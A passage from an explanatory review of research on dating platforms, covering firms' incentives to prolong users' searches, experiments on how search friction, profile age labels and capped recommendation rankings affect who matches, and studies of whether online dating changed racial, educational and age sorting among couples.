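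Platforms can also reply that success brings in new users by word of mouth. This is plausible, since many users find a partner on an app and their friends will often know how they met. Gieselmann's main model excludes this effect because the same number of people join in every period, however badly the platform treated earlier users. The 2024 version sketches a company that also cares about its reputation. Such a company would pair people efficiently if it cared only about the value of the matches it made.

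Çeldir tests the word-of-mouth argument more directly in a two-period version of the game. Couples leave after the first period, and the number of newcomers depends on how many matches the platform has made. If matches attract no newcomers, a company that maximises revenue favours popular users as strongly as before. The more matches contribute to growth, the closer its early recommendations come to those of a company that maximises matches. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a young platform therefore has reason to build a reputation, while a mature one may shift its attention to revenue. The word-of-mouth argument thus applies better to a start-up than to an app that most single people have already tried.

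Gieselmann's model is weakest in how it treats people who quit. Users won't join if they expect to be worse off, which limits how long the platform can delay a match. But once they have joined, their chance of quitting is the same in every period, however many unsuitable people the platform has shown them. If poor recommendations drive people away, delay loses the company future payments as well as goodwill. In Gieselmann's 2025 version, a higher chance of quitting makes a company that relies on advertising less willing to prolong the search.

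Frustrated users don't always leave, though. Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026) includes an interview with a 27-year-old in Chicago who was annoyed with the apps after several bad dates but planned to keep swiping because the apps felt essential to modern dating.

Real companies also know much less than the one in the model. They have to guess whom each user will like, and they know even less about who will be happy together. A user who sees a run of unsuitable profiles can't tell whether the company is deliberately delaying a match or just predicting poorly.

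### The companies' finances and a lawsuit

Dating companies have a financial reason to keep people searching. Marketplace reports that fewer than 10% of Grindr's users pay for a subscription, but they account for more than 80% of its revenue. "App-based" revenue was 82.1% of the total in the first quarter of 2026, down from 85.2% a year earlier, according to the company's filing. Grindr has launched an AI-powered tier at $120 a month, while most upgrades on dating apps cost between $15 and $50. A company that depends on so few customers loses a lot of revenue when one finds a partner and cancels, but it may also lose customers who pay for months and meet nobody.

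If companies have been prolonging searches, they have not prospered from it lately. Global dating app revenue fell in 2025 for the first time, according to Marketplace. In October 2026 Bumble agreed to a sale for $1.3 billion, less than a tenth of its 2021 valuation of about $14 billion. SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)* (2026) reports that the sale followed years of falling subscriber numbers and a 2025 plan to cut 30% of Bumble's staff.

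These losses might mean that users punish platforms that waste their time by leaving, but they might also mean that the platforms helped users find partners. SEXTECHGUIDE suggests that much of Bumble's original millennial user base has left the dating pool, some of them presumably with a partner they met on Bumble. A drop in subscribers doesn't show how many people left because they found a partner and how many gave up.

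It also does not show how a company will respond. Patrick Kump, an analyst quoted by Marketplace, says the industry originally relied on giving users "an abundance of swipes" and is now moving towards more personal interactions. Tinder, for example, has added a tab for in-person events. A company that is losing users has more reason both to repair its reputation and to earn as much as it can from those who remain.

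Some critics say that companies already act on the incentive to delay. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press accuses Match Group of not wanting its users to find love. Its author draws on personal experience and on work in trust and safety policy at a major technology platform. That background makes the account of the incentives somewhat more credible, but it is not evidence of what Match Group's ranking does.

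The plaintiff in *Oksayan v. MatchGroup*, filed in a federal court in northern California in February 2024, makes a related allegation that the company monopolises users' attention with notifications that "prey on users' fear of missing out". In October 2025, Gieselmann was still citing the case for the plaintiff's allegations rather than for any court finding. The allegation also concerns notifications rather than ranking, and a company could pester people to open its app and still show them the best profiles it can find.

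Internal test results would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a company tested two rankings on similar groups of users, found that one led to more relationships and the other to more revenue, and chose the one that made more money. Records of that decision would show that the company had acted on the incentive, which an economic model or a set of accounts cannot show.

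## Experiments that separate taste from platform design

If graduates on a dating platform mostly pair with other graduates, they may prefer graduates, or they may find it too hard to meet or approach anyone else. Economists call such obstacles search frictions, and they include the time it takes to look through profiles, the effort of writing a message and the fear of rejection. A platform can raise or lower these frictions without changing anyone's taste, so the mix of couples it produces may depend partly on its design.

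A study of an American dating site suggests that taste alone can explain most of the sorting there. Three later studies examine what happened when a platform told users who had liked them, changed the age on a profile, or limited how often its software recommended the same person.

### Couples predicted from taste alone

Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010), in *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, analysed the activity of 3,004 men and 2,783 women on a dating site in Boston and San Diego over three and a half months in 2003. Users chose an age range and a location, got a list of short profiles, opened the ones that interested them and wrote to whomever they liked. Unlike eHarmony, the site did not pick partners for its users.

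The records show which profiles each user opened and which of those people the user then wrote to, so Hitsch and colleagues could see whom each user had passed over. Men wrote to about 13% of the women whose profiles they opened, and women wrote to about 8% of the men. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each sex gave to age, looks, height, income, education, race and other traits.

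The method would mislead if people avoided writing to those they wanted most, but there was little sign that they did. A plain-looking man who expected a beautiful woman to ignore him might write to another woman instead, and wrongly appear to prefer her. Users had reason to expect to be ignored, since 71% of men's first messages and 56% of women's got no reply. Yet users at every level of attractiveness were more likely to write to better-looking people, and the effort of writing and the risk of rejection had an estimated deterrent effect close to zero.

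The study turned these preferences into couples using Gale–Shapley, the procedure of proposals and rejections that Hinge said it used. Suppose Adam and Clara have degrees, Ben and Dina do not, and all four want a partner with a degree. Both men propose to Clara. She keeps Adam and rejects Ben. Ben then proposes to Dina, who accepts. This outcome is stable because Adam and Clara prefer each other, even though Ben would prefer Clara and Dina would prefer Adam.

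The couples are sorted by education even though nobody wanted a partner like themselves. Ben and Dina are together because Adam and Clara were unavailable to them. If each of the four had wanted someone with their own level of education, the procedure would have paired them the same way. Sorting by taste can therefore come from competition for the same people or from a preference for similar people. When Hitsch and colleagues removed the preference for similarity from their estimates, they could no longer reproduce the sorting they had observed.

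Who proposes can also matter. Suppose Adam's first choice is Clara and Ben's is Dina, but Clara's is Ben and Dina's is Adam. Both men get their first choice if the men propose, and both women get theirs if the women propose. Both outcomes are stable, and economists call them man-optimal and woman-optimal. In the data from Boston and San Diego, the two versions gave almost identical results.

The next table compares the predicted couples with actual ones, which the study defined as pairs in which both people had sent contact details or suggested meeting. A correlation of 0 means partners' traits are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

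| Trait | Correlation between actual partners | Correlation between predicted partners |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Looks | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Height | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Body mass index | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Education | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The predictions are close except for looks and height. The prediction for looks may be off because only about a quarter of the site's users posted photos. The agreement is more impressive because the researchers fitted their model only to first messages, not to couples, and just 4% of men's first messages and 6% of women's led to an exchange of contact details.

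Hitsch and colleagues also asked whether a central matchmaker could have done better. They ranked all the potential partners for each user and compared the actual partner with the one the Gale–Shapley algorithm would have assigned. The assigned partner ranked higher by 4.6% of the list for men and 3.8% for women. Even these small gains are probably not real, because the researchers could not see the personal details that had drawn actual pairs together. The same comparison showed gains of about 8% on artificial data in which no gain was possible.

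On a site where people did their own searching, their tastes were enough to produce most of the sorting without a ranking algorithm. This is good evidence that software doesn't cause every pattern among couples who met online, but much weaker evidence about what happens when software chooses the twenty profiles a user sees.

Taste also explained less about who paired up outside the site. When Hitsch and colleagues reweighted their users to resemble the wider population, the predicted couples were less alike than real married couples, most of all in education. They suggest search frictions may explain the difference, since graduates mostly meet other graduates at college and work.

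### Telling users who had liked them

In 2016 a large North American dating platform ran an experiment on 100,000 new users. Half of them got thirty free days of a feature the platform normally sold, which put a heart on the profile of anyone who had already liked them. The other half could learn that someone had liked them only by liking that person first.

Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, studied the 15,805 heterosexual users in the experiment who viewed profiles one at a time on the mobile app. The app showed the control group profiles at random. The experiment changed only what users knew about the people they saw, so it tested the effect of information, not ranking.

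*So, Who Likes You?* (Bapna, McFowland and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, found that women with the hearts feature sent 7.4% more messages. Successful contacts, which both papers define as conversations of at least four messages, rose by 14.4% for women and 11.5% for men.

The people in these conversations also differed more from each other when users had the feature. When users wrote to someone who had already liked them and a sustained conversation followed, the average age gap was 4.5 years with the feature and 4.1 years without it. The gap in schooling was 2.0 years with the feature and 1.7 years without it. The two people were of different races in 61% of pairs with the feature and 57% without it, and had different body types in 63% compared with 57%.

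Yoo and colleagues explain this with a model of the decision to write. Leaving out some details, a user writes if

*chance of success × (value of a match − value of continuing to search) > cost of writing.*

Suppose a match with Clara would be worth 10 more to Ben than continuing to search, and writing to her takes effort that he values at 1. He will write only if he thinks his chance is better than 10%. He puts it at 5%, so he moves on. Then a heart shows him that Clara has liked him. Yoo and colleagues estimate that a woman's earlier like raises the chance that a man's message will succeed by about 28 percentage points. Ben's chance is now 33% and his expected gain is 3.3, so he writes, even though he likes Clara the same amount as before.

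Users' behaviour fits this account. Among women who had liked them, men became 5.8 percentage points more likely to write to those with whom their chance of success, based on both people's traits, was lowest, but only 2.5 points more likely to write to those with whom it was middling. Women followed the same pattern. A large difference in age or education usually lowers the chance of success, so users who write to people they had thought out of reach also write to people less like themselves.

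The effect on who paired with whom was still small. The differences in schooling, race and body type barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one or two such results could easily occur by chance when five traits are tested. The evidence for a difference in age is stronger. About two-thirds of the successful conversations began with someone who had not yet liked the user, and the feature had no consistent effect on those. Across both kinds of conversation, 58.1% of pairs differed in race with the feature and 57.5% without it, so the platform as a whole barely became more mixed.

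### How much of the sorting comes from friction

The experiment removed one friction for half of a group of newcomers. Yoo and colleagues used the random assignment to separate users' tastes from the frictions of liking and writing. To estimate what would happen without any frictions, they simulated couples among the 11,807 men and 3,998 women in their sample, first with these frictions and then, using the Gale–Shapley algorithm, without them.

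| Difference between partners | Men propose, with friction | Men propose, no friction | Women propose, with friction | Women propose, no friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age gap (years) | 3.95 | 4.61 | 5.10 | 5.27 |
| Schooling gap (years) | 1.28 | 1.69 | 1.52 | 1.64 |
| Different race | 43% | 58% | 63% | 55% |
| Desirability gap (in thirds) | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

When men propose, removing friction widens the average age gap from 3.95 to 4.61 years. The increase is 14% of the wider gap, so Yoo and colleagues attribute 14% of sorting by age to friction and the rest to taste. Using the same calculation, they attribute 24% of sorting by schooling and 26% of sorting by race to friction.

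To measure sorting by desirability, they divided each sex into three equal groups by how many people had written to each user in the month before the experiment, then counted how many groups apart two partners were. The paper's introduction attributes 88% of this sorting to friction, but its detailed results attribute 88% to taste and 12% to friction. The simulated gaps support the detailed results, since removing friction reduces the gap between partners from 1.03 groups to 0.90, a fall of 12%.

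Friction reduces sorting, because couples become more alike in desirability when it disappears, so the 12% is not a share of sorting caused by friction. In the experiment, too, the average desirability gap among pairs who began with an earlier like was smaller with the feature (0.88) than without it (0.93).

Desirability differs from age or race because almost everyone wants a desirable partner. When nothing stops people from approaching whom they like, the most desirable men and women end up together. In the example, if Adam is too nervous to write to Clara, she may settle for Ben. A feature that makes people less nervous about writing can therefore make partners less alike in age and schooling but more alike in popularity.

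The estimate for race depends on whether men or women propose. If women propose, removing friction lowers the share of mixed-race couples from 63% to 55%, but if men propose, it raises the share from 43% to 58%. Nobody on a dating app follows either rule strictly, so it isn't clear whether friction on this platform kept people of different races apart. When women propose, friction also explains only 3% of sorting by age, and the result for schooling is no longer statistically significant.

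Another weak point is the assumption that learning Clara likes him doesn't make Ben want her more. Yoo and colleagues defend it by noting that research on whether showing romantic interest makes a person more attractive has produced mixed results. If Clara's interest does make her more appealing to Ben, part of the effect attributed to lower friction comes from him wanting her more. The experiment can't distinguish the two, since both would lead him to write to her.

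The two American studies differ on how much of a burden it is to approach someone. Hitsch and colleagues found almost no burden, while Yoo and colleagues, who could compare randomly chosen groups, found a substantial one. Part of the difference may come from the platforms, since the first was a website where people paid to start conversations and the second was an app most people used for free. But both teams attribute most of the sorting to taste. In Yoo and colleagues' simulations, removing every friction gave the average man a partner only 2% to 3% higher in his ranking of all the women. For women the gain was between 1% and 10%, depending on who proposed.

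### A birthday on a marriage platform

When a woman turns 35, the age on her dating profile goes up by a year, although she is only a day older. *Happy Birthday?* (Otani, 2026) uses this jump to study how much the displayed age itself matters. The data come from IBJ, a Japanese platform for people who want to marry, whose services accounted for about 3.4% of the country's marriages in 2024. IBJ checks members' ages against official documents and records each pair's progress from the first request to an engagement.

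A member who is interested in someone applies for a formal meeting. If the other person accepts and the meeting goes well, the two begin trial dating, during which both may see other people. They may then date exclusively and eventually get engaged. Otani compared the applications each member received in about the three months before and the three months after their birthday, adjusting for the decline in activity after people join. Income, education and the other verified profile details don't automatically change on a birthday.

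A birthday moves a member across other people's age limits. About 99% of the searches that members save include an age range. When a woman turns 35, she leaves the range of men who accept women up to 34 and enters the range of men who want someone 35 or older. These gains and losses often cancel out, but the net effect depends on age. When a man turned 30, the number of women whose limits included him rose by 10.7%, whereas when a woman turned 36, the number of men whose limits included her fell by 8.3%.

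Overall, applications rose by an average of 0.21 per ten-day period for women and 0.08 for men, or roughly 8% and 4%. Most of the increase came from people whose age limits had always included the member, so age limits alone can't explain it. Within this group, applications from people older than the member rose by 0.33 for women and 0.14 for men, while those from younger people fell by 0.07 and 0.11. There was no similar shift towards richer or taller applicants, which is consistent with the age label being the cause.

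More applications did not lead to more engagements for women in their thirties. Otani found fewer accepted proposals for women after the birthday than before it at nine of the ten ages from 31 to 40, with the largest fall, about 22%, at 35. For men of the same ages, accepted proposals fell only at 31, 36 and 40.

Most of the women's loss occurred before couples met. Meetings per application fell by about 17%, but couples who met were about as likely as before to begin trial dating. Recipients decide whether to accept an application, so some of the loss may reflect women turning down the older men who were now applying. Otani estimates that the shift towards older applicants accounts for about a fifth of the drop in the share of applications that led to trial dating.

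The evidence on proposals is weaker than that on applications. Engagements are rare, and only the falls at 35 and 36 were statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how long people had been members, so a general loss of energy over time could explain part of the decline, though men would probably have shown it too.

Otani then estimated what would have happened if the displayed age had stayed the same after the birthday:

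- Applications to women in their thirties would have led to 12.9% more accepted proposals, 1,066 instead of 944.
- Applications to men in their thirties would have led to 6.7% fewer, 739 instead of 792.
- Men younger than the woman would have accounted for 21.9% of the proposals that began with an application to a woman in her thirties, up from 17.1%.

These figures classify couples by who received the first application. Every engagement involves a man and a woman, so the first two figures don't mean that women would marry more and men less. The calculation removes the estimated birthday effect at each stage separately. It doesn't account for the fact that members would notice and compete differently if IBJ stopped updating ages.

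The study shows that a label affects who approaches whom, but not exactly how. A man of 40 may find a woman more suitable once she is labelled 35. Or he may be more likely to see her, because members can sort search results by age and often search within a narrower range than the one they state. Otani has no record of which profiles each member saw in each search, and so cannot separate members' responses to the label from their exposure to the profile.

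The effect is hard to attribute to a change in the woman herself. Her full profile listed her year and month of birth both before and after the birthday, so anyone who opened it could have worked out that she was nearly 35. Many people evidently decided based on the age they saw first.

### Limiting how often the most responsive women appear

The Japanese dating service CoupLink has tested a change to the ranking itself. Its software makes a daily list of women for each man, who usually sends the first like. For every possible pair, it multiplies four predicted probabilities: that the man will log in, that he will like the woman, that she will log in, and that she will like him back. Each man sees the women with the highest scores.

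Under this rule, women who often log in and readily return likes appear on many lists. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 0.1% of women on a given day received 4.6% of all recommendations in the Tokyo region. A match with one of these women was about a third as likely to lead to an exchange of messages as a match with anyone else.

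The researchers therefore introduced a measure that discounts crowded matches. It assumes that a woman who gets several matches in one day will pursue only one of them, chosen at random. If she can expect *μ* matches, the number that count is

*1 − e*<sup>*−μ*</sup>*,*

which is also her chance of getting at least one. A woman who expects 3 matches contributes 0.95, and a woman who expects 0.5 contributes 0.39, for a total of 1.34. If the platform moves one expected match from the first woman to the second, they contribute 0.86 and 0.78. The total number of matches is still 3.5, but the number that count has risen to 1.64.

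To spread matches in this way, Sekiya and colleagues capped each woman's exposure at 1.5 predicted matches a day. Their software goes through all possible pairs from most to least promising, adding the woman to the man's list unless his list is full or she has reached her cap. Most women never reach the cap. In a simulation based on CoupLink's data, this method produced 21% fewer matches than the existing software but 7% more that counted, and it raised the average woman's chance of getting any match by 8%.

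CoupLink then used the capped ranking in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, from 13 to 26 January 2026. It kept the old ranking in Kansai and Tokai, which include Osaka and Nagoya. Sekiya and colleagues compared the change in daily results in Kanto with the change in the other two regions over the same period. They chose whole regions because users in one place compete for the same people. If half the men in Tokyo had got new lists, the women they stopped liking would have had more time for the other half, and the old ranking would have looked better than it was.

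The software predicted fewer total matches and a more even spread, as the simulation had suggested. Actual behaviour changed less. Women received 0.26 more likes on average, but there was no clear change in total matches, in matches that counted, or in the share of women who got at least one. Messaging did not improve and may have declined slightly.

The results look better when the top 0.1% of women each day are excluded. Among everyone else, matches that counted increased, and the chance of getting any match also rose, though this is less certain. But the excluded women are the ones who lost exposure under the new ranking, so this comparison leaves out most of the losers. It can fairly test whether the ranking moved attention as intended, but not whether users as a whole were better off. Sekiya and colleagues treat the statistical tests as suggestive because only one region used the new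 ranking and two others were combined for comparison.

Even so, the increase in likes is evidence that ranking affects whom users choose among. The men had the same app and the same women nearby, and a different ordering rule changed how many likes women received. The study doesn't report the age, education or other traits of the people who matched, so we don't know whether the rule also changed the kinds of couples that formed. CoupLink could probably find out from its existing records, because its prediction software already uses the details people give when they register.

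Of these studies, only the Kanto experiment changed a ranking algorithm. The other three report who paired with whom, and only Otani's follows couples as far as engagement.

| Study | What varied | Outcomes measured | Tests ranking? | Reports who paired with whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitsch and colleagues | Nothing on the site; actual couples compared with predicted ones | First messages and exchanges of contact details | No | Yes, by age, looks, height, body mass index, income and education |
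| Yoo and colleagues | Information about who had liked the user | Likes, messages and conversations of at least four messages | No | Yes, by age, schooling, race, body type and desirability |
| Otani | The age label on a profile | Applications, stages of dating and engagements | No, though the label may affect the order of search results | Yes, mainly by age |
| Sekiya and colleagues | The ranking, through a cap on exposure | Likes, matches and messages | Yes | No |

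## Whether couples have become more or less alike

Researchers can rarely link a dating company's data to marriage records. So to find out whether online dating has changed who pairs up with whom across a country, they either ask people how they met their partners or compare places where dating platforms are more and less popular.

### Same-race couples in a changing population

Couples can become more or less alike even if people choose partners exactly as they did before. Imagine a town where 90% of both men and women are white and 10% are Black. Random pairing would make 82% of couples (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) same-race and 18% mixed. Suppose only 9% are mixed, half as many as chance would produce.

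Thirty years later, the town is 70% white and 30% Black. Random pairing would now make 42% of couples mixed. If the townspeople still form half as many mixed couples as chance would produce, 21% are mixed. The share of same-race couples has fallen from 91% to 79%, although people sort by race as strongly as before. If the share had stayed at 91%, people would now be sorting by race much more strongly.

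Some researchers measure sorting by comparing odds instead, and they can reach a different conclusion about the same couples. In the town's early years, the odds that a white person's partner is white are about 23 times the odds that a Black person's partner is white. Thirty years later the ratio is about 10.5, so by this measure sorting has weakened.

### American couples since 2008

Among Americans who married between 2008 and 2018, the share with a spouse of the same race fell by about 3 percentage points, according to Hwang and colleagues. The population grew more diverse in those years, so some of this fall would probably have happened even if people's tendency to marry within their race had not changed.

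Sorting by education stopped rising well before dating apps existed. *Eight Decades of Educational Assortative Mating* (Hirschl, Schwartz and Boschetti, 2024) uses census data from 1940 to 2020 and finds that an increase documented in earlier research did not continue. It stalled around 1990 and began to reverse in the 2000s, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is assortative mating by education declining?* (2024). Tinder didn't fully launch until 2013, so it can't have started the reversal, though older dating websites may have contributed.

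Cheremukhin, Restrepo-Echavarria and Tutino (2024), in *Marriage Market Sorting in the U.S.*, looked for changes in sorting while online dating spread. Their model assumes that aiming for a particular kind of partner takes effort, and they use it to infer from actual marriages whom people were aiming for. They score sorting from 0, where everyone pursues the same kinds of partner, to 1, where each kind of person pursues a different kind. Between 2008 and 2021, the average score was 0.60 for race, 0.56 for age, 0.47 for education and 0.33 for income. The scores hardly changed, though sorting by age rose slightly towards the end and sorting by race may have fallen slightly.

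Cheremukhin and colleagues reason that if apps had made it easier to find a suitable partner, people would have become choosier and couples more alike. Since neither happened, they conclude that the main difficulty in searching is the effort of judging people, which technology has not reduced. But different platforms may also have had opposite effects that cancelled out. A flat national trend can't rule this out, because no one can observe how people in the United States would have paired up without dating apps.

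Between 1980 and 2020, couples became more alike in education and in skill, which Cheremukhin and colleagues measure by the average wage in a person's occupation. They estimate that this stronger sorting explains about half of the rise in income inequality among married-couple households, and that it raised the Gini index by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Cheremukhin and colleagues attribute those 3 points to women's gains in education and employment. Fortune (2024) attributed them to dating apps, which is not what the study found. In 1960 and 1980, many men looked for wives with little education or income, which the researchers interpret as a preference for a wife who would run the home. By 2020, men more often looked for women as educated as themselves. Much of the change came before most people dated online, and sorting barely changed while the apps spread.

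Whether sorting raises or lowers inequality also depends on whether the comparison is with random pairing or with 1980. Cheremukhin and colleagues found in an earlier draft that incomes are considerably more equal across married couples than they would be under random pairing, because people with low incomes often marry people with high incomes. Changes in partner choice since 1980 can still have made household incomes less equal.

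### Couples who met online

Ortega and Hergovich's *The Strength of Absent Ties* (2017) gives a reason to expect more interracial couples. In their model, people mostly know others of their own race but choose partners for other traits, and online dating adds a few links between strangers. Suppose a woman knows 20 single men, 19 of them of her own race. If race doesn't matter to her, the chance that the man who suits her best is of another race is 1 in 20. If she meets ten more men on an app, five of her own race and five of another, the chance rises to 6 in 30, or 1 in 5. When everyone gains a few such links, the model predicts an almost fully mixed society.

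Hitsch and colleagues found that real online dating users in Boston and San Diego had racial preferences. A larger pool makes it easier for people who want a partner of their own race to find one. Theory therefore can't settle whether online dating makes couples more or less alike.

Thomas (2019), in *Online Exogamy Reconsidered*, compared American couples who had met online with those who had met in other ways. The sample was 3,036 couples who met after 1995, drawn from the 2009 and 2017 rounds of the Stanford survey on how couples meet. Thomas also allowed for the mix of people living near each respondent. Otherwise, if online dating were most popular in diverse cities, it might seem to cause mixed couples that would have formed there anyway.

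Couples who had met online were about 6 percentage points more likely to be interracial than couples who had met offline. They were 7.5 points more likely to include one person with a degree and one without, and 12.5 points more likely to differ in religion. But they were closer in age, by more than half a year on average and by almost a year if they had met through a dating site or app. They were no more or less likely to support different political parties.

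The racial difference was clearest among couples who had met in other online spaces, such as chat rooms and games. These couples were 8.4 percentage points more likely to be interracial than couples who had met offline. The evidence for dating sites and apps was marginal, but the sample was too small to show that the two kinds of online meeting differed. Some of the apparent effect of online dating on interracial couples may therefore come from these other spaces rather than from dating platforms.

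Even if meeting online caused the whole difference, the national effect is modest. Thomas estimates that if nobody had met online, the share of new couples who were interracial would have been about 1.8 points lower in the 2010s. This is roughly the 6-point difference multiplied by the 31% of new couples who had met online. Interracial couples would still have become more common, but slightly more slowly. The estimate leaves out indirect effects, such as an interracial couple who met online introducing their friends to each other.

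The main weakness is that people who are open to a partner of another race or religion may be more likely to look online. If only unusually open-minded people had dated online in the early years, the difference should have shrunk as online dating became common. Thomas found no clear sign that it did, but people who date online could still differ from others in ways the survey did not record.

A newer analysis of the 2017 survey supports the finding on age but not those on race and education. *Dating apps tend to encourage age similarity rather than diversity* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 3,292 adults by Jisu Park of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research. People who had met their partner online had about 37% lower odds of an age gap of six years or more, but overall they were no more or less likely to have a partner of the same race or education. Thomas used both rounds of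 the survey, left out couples who had met before 1996 and took account of local diversity. Any of these choices could explain the difference.

Park mainly asked why same-sex couples are less alike than different-sex couples. About 30% of the same-sex couples were interracial, compared with 20% of the different-sex couples, and 41% had an age gap of six years or more, compared with 25%. Same-sex couples were also three times as likely to have met online. But meeting online did not explain why they mixed more by race or education, and the age gaps would probably have been even larger without online meeting. Among same-sex couples, those who met online were more likely to be interracial, though the sample had only 298 same-sex couples.

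The evidence is most consistent for age, and filters are a likely reason. In a survey by Hwang and colleagues, 59% of online daters said they had filtered by age, more than for any other trait. People also meet others of many ages at work and in their families, so going online widens their choice of ages less than their choice of races or religions.

Results from South Korea differ. In *Effect of Online Dating on Assortative Mating*, Lee (2016) used verified information about people and their spouses and found that online dating weakened sorting by occupation and home area but strengthened sorting by education and other demographic traits. Lee also tested how far unmeasured differences between online daters and other people could explain these results, and judged them robust. *How couples meet and assortative mating in Canada* reviews earlier research and lists six Western countries, including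 Germany, Spain and Australia, where couples who met online were more likely to differ in education. The effect of meeting online on educational sorting evidently varies, and may depend on whom people would otherwise have met through school, work and family, and on what the platforms let them select.

### States where Tinder became popular

Hwang and colleagues asked whether marriages changed in states where a particular platform became popular, rather than comparing online daters with everyone else. They used American Community Survey data on 766,074 heads of household who had married between 2008 and 2018 at ages 20 to 50. About 88% had a spouse of the same race. That share ranged from 91% among white respondents to 48% among American Indians and Alaska Natives, and was 76% among Hispanic respondents. Only 44% of the sample had a spouse with the same level of education.

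Dating companies don't publish user numbers for each state and year. Hwang and colleagues therefore estimated how often people in each state searched Google for the names of eleven platforms. Searches for Tinder surged after its 2013 launch, and were most common in Massachusetts, which has many universities. Leaving out some details, their model is

*chance of a same-race spouse = effect of each platform × its popularity in that state and year + state average + national change that year + state trend + other characteristics of the person and the state.*

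If same-race marriages in Massachusetts fall faster than the national change and the state's own trend would predict, just as Tinder becomes popular there, the model attributes the extra fall to Tinder. It also allows for the state's racial mix, ratio of men to women and average racial attitudes, so it deals with the population problem in the town example.

When Tinder's popularity was one standard deviation higher, same-race marriages were 0.9 percentage points less common. A standard deviation here is the typical gap between a platform's popularity in one state and year and its average across all of them. The equivalent difference for eHarmony was 0.4 points less common, but for Match.com and Zoosk it was 0.5 points more common. The other seven platforms showed no clear effect.

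The share of marriages between people with the same level of education barely changed. Only Coffee Meets Bagel had a clear effect, reducing same-education marriages by 0.4 points per standard deviation. When Hwang and colleagues left the other ten platforms out of the model, Tinder seemed to reduce same-education marriages by 1.1 points. That effect disappeared when they included the other platforms, so researchers who study only one popular app can easily attribute the effects of other apps to it.

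Hwang and colleagues note that 0.9 points is nearly 30% of the 3-point national decline in same-race marriages. This comparison gives a sense of the effect's size, but it doesn't mean that Tinder caused 30% of the decline. Whether it did depends on how much Tinder's popularity rose nationally and whether the national changes in those years had other causes.

The Tinder result is also less certain than its size suggests. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level when Tinder is analysed alone, but only at the looser 10% level when the model includes all eleven platforms. The study tested each platform on two outcomes, and five of the 22 results were significant at the 10% level, compared with about two expected by chance.

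Other checks mostly support the result. Before 2013, the states where Tinder later became most popular had no unusual trend in same-race marriages. The estimate was still 0.9 points when the researchers used only marriages from 2010 to 2015. The effect was stronger among people born after 1980 and people with internet access at home. But it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared the top half of states by interest in Tinder with the bottom half, instead of comparing the top quarter with the rest.

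To interpret the estimate as causal, one must also assume that people everywhere would respond to Tinder in the same way. If it spread fastest where people were already keen to date people of other races, its effect in Massachusetts would be a poor guide to its effect in Mississippi. Hwang and colleagues included racial attitudes partly for this reason, but acknowledge that they can't test the assumption. They also use searches to measure how much attention a platform gets, which is related to but different from how many people use it.

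### Race filters

Hwang and colleagues conclude that filters explain only part of the difference between platforms. Tinder had no race filter, while Match.com and Zoosk did, which might explain why they had opposite effects. But eHarmony also offered a race filter to paying users and was associated with fewer same-race marriages, and Coffee Meets Bagel had an education filter and was associated with fewer same-education ones. The filters the researchers found in 2022 may also differ from those the platforms offered when these couples met.

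In early 2022, researchers surveyed 1,986 white and Black Americans born between 1971 and 1991 about their serious relationships, up to five each. Of those who had dated online, 23% had used a race filter and 15% an education filter. Black users and people with a strong preference for a partner of their own race were more likely to filter by race.

The researchers then looked at 402 people with at least two serious relationships. Comparing partners the same person met online and offline controls for whatever stays constant about that person, such as their upbringing. In the more densely populated states, partners met online were about 9 percentage points less likely to be of the same race as the person, though the result was only marginally significant. The effect disappeared among people with a stronger than average preference for their own race, and using a race filter made no clear difference.

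In the less densely populated states, meeting online had no clear overall effect on whether partners were of the same race. But among people who had used a race filter, partners met online were about 28 percentage points more likely to be of the same race than partners met offline. Among people who hadn't used one, there was no clear difference. The increase among filter users came mostly from those who strongly preferred their own race. People with the same preference who didn't use a filter were not significantly more likely to find a same-race partner online.

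This makes sense if such people struggle to find a partner of their own race nearby and use the filter to search farther away. The filter would help them act on a preference they already had. But the less densely populated states contributed only 195 people, and few of them can have both used a race filter and met partners online and offline. The survey didn't ask which races people had selected, or whether they had used the filter to find a particular partner. It also recorded their preferences after the relationships had begun, and years with a same-race partner might have strengthened their preference for partners of their own race.

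### Counties in the desktop and mobile eras

Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026), in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, measured use more directly. For 2002 to 2013, they used web browsing records from 45,000 to 100,000 American households a year. For 2017 to 2023, excluding 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, they used records of when people opened apps on their phones, from two panels whose members were paid to share their data. For each county and year, they calculated how often the average panel member visited a dating site or opened a dating app.

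A simple comparison of counties could mislead. When a large factory closes, people in that county may date online more because they have more free time and marry less because they have less money. Ershov and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that changes how much people in a county date online but doesn't affect their relationships in any other way.

The researchers' main instrument for a county's online dating use is the use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. Apps such as Tinder and Hinge can show users people up to 160 kilometres away, so when more people join in one county, the apps become more useful to people in nearby counties, and some of them join too. The researchers predict each county's use from its neighbours' use and characteristics, then test whether marriages and couples change with the predicted use. They exclude the closest counties because an event there,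 such as a factory closure, might affect both places.

The next table shows the estimated effect of a 1% increase in dating sessions. The changes in the first three rows are percentages of the existing share, so a fall of 0.07% in a share of 44% is about 0.03 percentage points. The figures for education and employment come from applying the paper's conversion method to its estimates.

| Outcome | Desktop sites, 2002–2013 | Mobile apps, 2017–2023 |
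|---|---|---|
| Share of couples of the same race | No clear effect | +0.064% |
| Share with the same education | −0.07% | No clear effect |
| Share in which both work | −0.06% | −0.07% |
| New marriages | No clear effect | −0.40% |
| New divorces | +0.50% | −0.33% |

In the mobile era, sorting by race increased among both white and Black couples. In the desktop era, sorting by education fell, mainly because more wives were better educated than their husbands. Ershov and colleagues describe this decline as a departure from a long-term rise in educational sorting. But Hirschl and colleagues found that the rise had stalled around 1990, so the decline may fit the national trend.

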